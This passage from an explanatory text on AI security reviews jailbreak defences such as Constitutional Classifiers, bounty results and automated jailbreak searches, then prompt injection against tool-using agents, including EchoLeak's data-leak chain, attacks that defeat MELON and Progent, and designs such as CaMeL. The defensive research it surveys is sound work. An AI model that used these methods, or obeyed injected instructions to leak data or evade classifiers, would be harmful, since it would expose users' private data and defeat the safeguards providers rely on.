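A language model without refusal training then writes questions that cover every item on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks. The designers add ordinary questions and answers from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. As in adversarial training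 of image classifiers, the training data contain simulated attacks, but no exact distance defines which attacks to include.

Two classifiers, both adapted from language models, use these data. The input classifier checks the user's whole prompt before the model answers. Chatbots display their answers word by word, and a provider can't take back what the user has already read, so the output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

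During training, the prediction after token T combines the current score s_T with the highest score so far:

p_T = (1 − ω) s_T + ω max(s₁, …, s_T).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training, shifting the training from separate token scores to their maximum. The maximum matches how the classifier is used. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer stops at the third token, and the fourth score makes no difference. But training on the maximum from the start is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the parameters, so the classifier first learns from every token's score.

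### Two months of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with people recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Of 800 applicants, they invited 405, and about 183 of those took an active part. Over two months, the participants tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. They knew how the system was built, and could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

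A language model graded each answer by comparing it with key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. At the stricter standard of matching the unguarded model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant managed six by combining several reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they usually quote "over 3,000".

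One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifiers. The system sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. An attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system, and a test of the classifiers alone would have missed this one.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A system that refused every request would have passed the same test, so the result is little evidence that a defence a company could sell would work. The designers then built smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content, designed to refuse fewer harmless requests. They tested these with automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including kinds not in the training data.

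| | Without classifiers | With the improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and is not statistically significant. If it is accurate, the classifiers would wrongly refuse about 3,800 conversations in every million. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists would be affected more than other users.

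These attempts were prepared in advance, and nobody adjusted them in response to the classifiers' decisions. People had therefore spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was too strict to use, while the practical version had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

### The public challenge

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

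No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

The company argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and train the classifiers on what it found. It has since treated the defence as needing continual repair. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version, and the company now runs a Model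 Safety Bug Bounty Program for deployed systems.

### The 2026 successor

In the original design, one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further tests found harmful exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful enough by itself to be flagged. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer as the model writes it and takes the prompt into account. It cost 50 per cent more to run than the pair, so most of their remaining work went into reducing that cost.

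They did this with two classifiers. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange, then sends suspicious ones to the second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the chatbot's own network has already computed while writing the answer. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, much like the linear spam filters. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system then combines both scores:

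final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

A probe that works in the middle of an answer is hard to train because two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them may become harmful. Since each training label covers a whole exchange, ordinary training would teach the probe to score that paragraph at about one half. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

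Paid participants attacked four versions of the system, each with eight target questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the original design | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
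| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly needs much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design.

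The evidence that the final version is more secure is weaker than it appears from the flaw rates. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that version and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the original design's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, participants would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time even if the final version were no more secure. The tests also used different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed.

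Test results also depend on who the attackers are. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests many companies' models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. They also compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. The older system took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, while the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

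This progress is uneven. The institute found that other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get answered, even on the same model, because some safeguards cover only one subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the time needed to break a model's defences against biological misuse at about five hours and stresses that robustness varies by subject and provider. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can easily remove its refusal training and switch off any separate classifier.

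More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. It expects even the best safeguards only to delay misuse, because other developers will eventually build equally capable models more cheaply. The delay gives governments and companies time to prepare.

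### A price for each model

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched at the end of July 2026, uses a measure that doesn't depend on how long a person takes. It estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by running prepared attacks automatically. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker chose.

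The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 harmful requests for each. To save money, every combination was first run on eight requests per subject. Those that worked on at least half were run on 24 more, and those that did so again were run on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one subject, a looser standard than Anthropic's challenge used.

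| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because nobody can calculate an average cost from zero successes. As a rule of thumb, if none of 1,000 random attempts works, the true success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, so an attacker would need at least several hundred attempts on average. The cost could be far higher if no such jailbreak exists among the combinations.

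A cheaper attack may also exist among the methods that were not tested. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's behaviour, though they say such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The test was therefore not adaptive in the sense used in research on image classifiers, and the two zeros show only that the models resist common attacks. The prices are also calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

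The low prices are easier to interpret than the high ones. The automatic graders missed about a quarter of successful jailbreaks and rarely counted a failure as a success, so the two weaker models are probably no safer than the table suggests. But Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues had found that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another lowered it to 32 per cent. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss shrinks as models become more capable.

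An attacker who fails against one model can try another, so a company's safeguards are less useful when a competitor's equally capable model can be broken for $58. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard based on defences that other companies already use.

### When software does the searching

Hours of effort are hard to compare, even when people do all the work, because they can measure different things. The 3,700 hours of the public challenge are the total for 339 people, most of whom made no progress. In the later bounty on the original design, the participants who found universal jailbreaks reported taking 27 hours on average. The UK institute's seven hours are the time that specialists needed. These figures don't show that one system was hundreds of times harder to break than another.

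Automated attacks are a more serious problem. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. The only information the method needs is whether the provider blocks an input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The many hours people had spent attacking that defence showed how hard it was for people to break, but gave little indication of how well it would resist a program that can make attempts day and night.

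Expert hours are still useful for comparing two systems if the same team attacks both with the same tools. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours shows that an easy public method had stopped working, which matters for attackers who have neither expertise nor good software. But a developer can't treat seven hours as a fixed level of protection, because one expert can spend that time once and share the result, or write a program that makes the next search faster.

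For an automated search, a better measure is how much activity the attacker must expose to the provider. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, who developed the automated method, report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attacks it finds are hard to stop in a single exchange, but that the search itself triggers relatively many flags. A provider that counts flags for each user can therefore end the search early, while one that only blocks each flagged message lets it continue.

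Suppose a search triggers 100,000 flags and the provider bans an account after 50. The attacker then needs 2,000 accounts, which would cost $2,000 without identity checks and $100,000 with them, at the account prices assumed earlier for distillation. If 0.05 per cent of an honest user's requests were wrongly flagged, which is the average rate, that user would reach 50 flags after about 100,000 requests. A chemist might reach the limit much sooner, so the provider would need to review such accounts before banning them.

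## Assistants that read untrusted text and use tools

Many people now use agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, file search and payments. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it has finished the task. Some of what it reads comes from strangers, who can hide instructions in the text, an attack called prompt injection. The customer is the victim of this attack, so the provider can't respond by banning them, as it could with a customer who keeps attacking a chatbot.

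The attacker controls an email, web page or file that the agent will read, but not the user's request, the model or the tools. The attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask for. The attacker usually wants the agent to do something, such as send them a private document or pay money into their account.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command instead of a name and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text.

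*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this solution doesn't work inside a language model. A database language has a grammar that separates commands from values, but ordinary language does not. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and it has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. A developer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned only a tendency to respect them.

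Whether text is data or an instruction also depends on what the user asked for. "Please send the invoice to the accounts department" in an email is data if the user asked for a summary, but an instruction if the user asked the agent to deal with the email.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could find the email, follow the instructions in it and leak private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it, and said no customers had been affected.

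The attack worked only if several things were true at once.

| Condition | What would have removed it |
|---|---|
| Copilot searched mail from outside the company along with internal files | Leaving outside mail out of searches unless the user asks for it |
| The filter for injected instructions passed the email, which seemed to address a human reader | A better filter, though the attacker could reword the email |
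| The model had the stranger's text and private data in front of it together | Processing the two separately |
| The model obeyed the email and put private data into a web address in its answer | Not letting the model compose web addresses |
| The software that removes outside links from answers missed one way of writing them | Removing links in every format |
| The employee's screen loaded an image from that address automatically | Loading images only after a click |
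| The list of sites allowed to supply images included a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker | Taking that service off the list |

Only two of these conditions, how the filter classified the message and whether the model followed the instructions in it, depended on a learned component. The others were ordinary software decisions, and some could have been changed with little inconvenience to users, since few people would miss images that load automatically in Copilot's answers. Leaving out all outside mail would disrupt users' work much more, because they often ask about that mail. Blocking one way of leaking data also leaves others available. For example, an agent that can send email can leak a file without loading an image.

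### Three families of defence

A filter is a separate classifier that checks each email or page before the agent reads it, much as Constitutional Classifiers check a chatbot's conversations for jailbreaks. A company can add one without changing the agent. However, an attacker can disguise an injection as an ordinary notice, such as a company policy that a certain file must be deleted whenever someone moves a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch this would also remove many genuine notices.

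Developers can instead train the model to ignore injected instructions, using examples in which the data contain an instruction and the correct answer disregards it. Some also use prompting techniques such as "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and "spotlighting", which marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it.

Training helps, but an attacker can try repeatedly, and sending a hundred emails is easy. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, on coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

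The remaining family of defences is built on the assumption that an injection will sometimes fool the model. These defences restrict what the agent can then do, much as the telephone check limited the bank's losses. For example, the software could stop an agent from sending email once it has read a stranger's text. This rule doesn't depend on detecting the injection, but it also prevents the agent from replying to honest strangers.

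### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Two deal mainly with jailbreaks and the rest with prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence.

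Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed the model's gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, rewarding it for those that worked. The third was a search program that kept a pool of injections and had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. The researchers gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

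The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection. The success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | Prompts | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
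| MELON | Running the agent twice | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent. When Nasr and colleagues tried the fixed attacks from a standard benchmark against spotlighting and sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1 per cent. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure where they could. The attacker also saw the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not.

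MELON shows that keeping a defence's design secret adds little protection if an attacker can guess it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. Without information about the second run, the search program succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When given that information, it wrote injections that told the model to ignore them when summarising, and it succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

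People were still the best attackers. Together, the competitors broke every case in a selected set, while the search program broke 69 per cent. A designer who tests a defence only with automated attacks may therefore badly overestimate how well it works. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far more reliably than people do.

None of the twelve defences sets the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which five of the researchers had also helped design, does set the plan first.

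### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two language models, a privileged model that takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL handles a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

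Before anything opens the notes, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program step by step.

| Step | Who does it | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | A tool | The notes file |
| Pick out the name of the document | Quarantined model | The notes file |
| Pick out Bob's address | Quarantined model | The notes file |
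| Fetch the document | A tool | The drive, using a name from the notes |
| Send the document to the address | A tool, after a policy check | – |

The privileged model never receives the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to the plan. If an attacker inserts a line telling the assistant to forward the whole folder to an outside address, the assistant does not act on it. Untrusted text can at most affect which of the plan's existing branches the assistant follows.

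The quarantined model answers narrow questions about the notes and must use a fixed format, such as an email address, but it can still give a wrong answer. If the attacker's line says that Bob has a new address, the quarantined model may return that address, and Willison's original design would have sent the document there.

CaMeL guards against this with labels called capabilities. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and passes these labels on to everything computed from the value. Bob's supposed address therefore carries a label showing that it came from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always let the agent read notes but let it send documents only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address isn't on the trusted list, so CaMeL asks the user to approve it. If the attacker had instead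 changed the document's name to that of a confidential file, a policy could block sending the file to anyone not listed as a reader on its label.

This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. It limits where data can go, while the fixed plan limits what the agent can do.

### What CaMeL's guarantee costs and leaves out

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated settings such as a bank and an office. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without a defence. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

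The guarantee covers actions but not text, so a poisoned report can still produce a misleading summary, which the user may then act on. The CaMeL paper also describes ways to leak data without breaking any of the system's rules. Suppose a plan fetches a public web page only if a private file contains a certain word. A visit then tells the page's owner that the file contains the word, even though the assistant never sent the file. An attacker may also be able to cause an error that depends on private information, so that whether the error occurs reveals something about that information.

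Users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. They also have to approve unusual actions, and people who see many such requests may start approving them automatically. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, including any text from a stranger that the user pastes into it.

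A similar failure can occur when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. A coordinator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent, summarise it and ask a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the data.

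Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with the fix. Individual protection therefore can't guarantee security, even though it stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly with the strongest models.

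### Adaptive tests of restrictive designs

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most evidence for CaMeL and similar designs comes from fixed attacks. They call these defences "out-of-band" because the checks happen outside the model. They tested one of them, Progent, against adaptive attacks.

Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools and limits on their use. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the list. The language model can also update the list as the agent works, so the attacker tried to get the harmful action permitted by disguising it as a routine step that the user had already authorised.

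| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks in each of three settings, and in one setting no attack succeeded even without a defence. They work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and their results have not been peer reviewed. Progent also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

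*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an attack that a language model repeatedly rewrites. The language model is given earlier injections and their success rates, proposes an explanation for the results, and writes a new injection. It does this six times for each target. It isn't told which defence is in place, and its only feedback is how often each injection succeeds, which a real attacker could find out by counting the payments that arrive.

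These are the results for some of the defences on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, partly by a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Restrictive designs did better than filters, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its data tracking, which works however an attacker words an injection, provided the policies are right. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an injection's wording can still affect it to some extent, as it can with a filter.

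The claim that these designs resist rewording therefore held up in this test. However, the attack was much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, so a high success rate is stronger evidence against a defence than a low one is in its favour. Ma and colleagues also found that the choice of model can affect the success rate more than the choice of defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence, so a test on that model alone would have made every defence look good.

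The claim that security requires little loss of performance is less well supported. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In the *AutoDojo* tests, however, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed when no attack was present more than any other defence on four of the five models. The difference may come partly from the models, since CaMeL relies on the model to write a correct plan in advance, and o3 is much better at this than GPT-4o-mini.

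### A definition that a proof can check

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a definition of security that an agent can be proved to meet. The definition compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks beyond those of the reference agent.

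A leak here is a pair of runs, r₁ and r₂, with different private data, in which

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) but Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. If the attacker sends the same input in two runs with different private data and sees different results, the attacker learns which data the agent holds. For every such pair of runs, the reference agent must have a pair that reveals the same difference, though the attacker may have to send a different input to see it.

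Suppose a user tells an agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects the instruction "send your calendar" learns only what he could have learned by asking for a meeting, so the agent is still relatively secure. If an injection also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent is no longer relatively secure, because the reference agent would never send the code. Under an older definition, noninterference, nothing the attacker sees may depend on private data, so this agent would count as insecure even when it works as the user intended.

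Dongol proves that any plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection makes only one tool call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The software can't wait to withdraw the tools until the agent is about to read something secret, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

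User approval works only if it is specific. If the user approves "send an email", an injection can make the agent use that approval to send private data before it sends the reply the user wanted. Approving the exact message prevents this. But an attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether the private data happen to match the approved reply.

The study covers 25 small example agents, including some with labels like CaMeL's, and gives computer-checked proofs that some are secure and others insecure. The results apply to a real product only if it meets the proofs' assumptions, for example that every tool call passes through the software that enforces the restrictions.

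Dongol's basic definition can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a four-digit code is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The real agent still counts as secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that would tell them apart. But a wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 codes, while the injection reveals the right one at once. An agent that refuses to do anything also meets the definition, so designers have to test usefulness separately.

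The definition leaves out attacks that do damage without leaking data, such as deleting files. It also leaves out the many agents that choose each action as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

### Strict designs and useful work

Critics of strict designs object that users often can't say in advance what an agent should do. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do what Alice asked in her email. If the agent must treat the email only as data, it has no instruction to carry out.

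Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in the request, with open-ended requests, which leave the action to a document such as a to-do list. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3 per cent of the fully specified tasks and 54.2 per cent of the open-ended ones. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of task. But on many open-ended tasks they did this by allowing only tools that read information, which would also stop the agent from carrying out the to-do list.

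One response is to adjust permissions to the risk. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work at the AI company Perplexity, combines firm limits with flexible ones. The firm limits come from the request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and from a list of tools that similar tasks normally use. The flexible limits cover the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, each flexible limit is set at the level that 95 per cent of similar harmless tasks stayed within.

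If the agent breaks a firm limit, the software blocks the action. If the agent exceeds a flexible limit, the software pauses it, asks it to reconsider and raises the limit by half. For example, the software would pause an agent with a flexible limit of ten tool calls before the eleventh, then raise the limit to 15. These limits can catch attacks in which no single step is forbidden, such as an injection that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. They are less effective against an attack that needs only one permitted action.

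RATION cut the attack success rate to at most 1.4 per cent on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, while the agents still completed most of their tasks. On a harder benchmark, where another agent devised the attacks, the rate fell only from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent, which is still high for an agent that handles payments.

ARGUS instead lets a document's contents determine what the agent does, but checks the reasons for each action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a "service charge" payable to another account. ARGUS traces each part of a proposed payment back to the text that supports it and marks suspicious passages. It allows the payment only if it fits the user's request and the remaining text justifies it. In 320 test cases of this kind, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent. The agent completed 87.5 per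 cent of tasks when there was no attack and used 24 per cent more tokens.

Flexible permissions also create new openings for attackers. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied Progent in long conversations. The agent completed 12 per cent of later tasks when Progent kept the permissions from the first request, and 68 per cent with new permissions for each request. But when a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a model-written summary and present it as a message from the user. Progent then treats anything in the summary as the user's own words.

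In one test, the user had said which account to pay the rent into, and an attacker's notice mentioned a different one. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases when one model wrote them and 59 per cent when another did. Permissions based on the user's original words never allowed it. Fei and colleagues therefore keep an authenticated copy of everything the user says and derive permissions only from that copy. With this design, no attack succeeded in 40 test conversations.

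This doesn't help when the user leaves the account number to a document. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges documents by their text alone. If p_L is the chance that it accepts a genuine record and p_A the chance that it accepts a forged one, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side measures how much the system's input text differs between the two cases, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If it is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 per cent of genuine electricity bills, it will accept at least 85 per cent of forged ones. A better filter or a more capable model can't change this limit. The agent has to check where the bill came from, for example by downloading it from the customer's account with the electricity company instead of taking it from an email.

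## Deciding which attacks to prepare for

An attacker could target a company's bill-paying agent by forging bills, poisoning the model the company downloaded, hiding instructions in an email or stealing the passwords the agent uses. Few companies can afford to prepare for all of these. In the earlier cases, the designers had already chosen an attacker, but a company with a limited budget has to decide for itself which attacks to prepare for, by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

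Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe this as a matter of costs and benefits. Attackers act only if they expect to gain more than they spend, and defenders pay for a defence only if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. Most controls affect several attacks, so the savings have to be added up. If a control lowers the yearly probability of attack i from p_i to q_i, and a successful attack costs L_i, the control is worth buying if

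yearly cost of the control < Σ (p_i − q_i) L_i, summed over all the attacks it affects.

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that its data supplier plants a backdoor, which would cost $3 million, and a 1 per cent chance that an insider manipulates the model, which would cost $5 million. The expected yearly losses are $60,000 and $50,000. Confirming large transfers by telephone costs $70,000 a year and would prevent 80 per cent of both losses, saving $88,000. The bank would reject this control if it considered either attack alone, because it would save only $48,000 or $40,000. But if the chance of a backdoor is really 1 per cent, the total saving falls to $64,000, which is less than the control costs.

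A bank can estimate its losses from its own accounts, but it has much less evidence about how likely an attack is. To judge this, it can look at which attacks other people have carried out, how often systems like its own give attackers the access they need, and how much effort an attack takes.

### What ATLAS records

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE bases it on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. So an attack can appear in ATLAS even if no criminal has used it.

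ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) explains the three main terms. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is the general method, and a procedure is the exact way someone carried it out. In the Cylance bypass, for example, the tactic was to avoid detection, the technique was to evade a learned model, and the procedure was to add text from a video game to malware. ATLAS also lists countermeasures to particular techniques, called mitigations, and case studies that describe an incident or demonstration step by step.

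According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, 14 of the tactics come from ATT&CK and two are new. "AI Model Access" covers gaining query access to a model or obtaining its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a surrogate or planting a backdoor.

In September 2025, MITRE began publishing a grade for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

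| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in research |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

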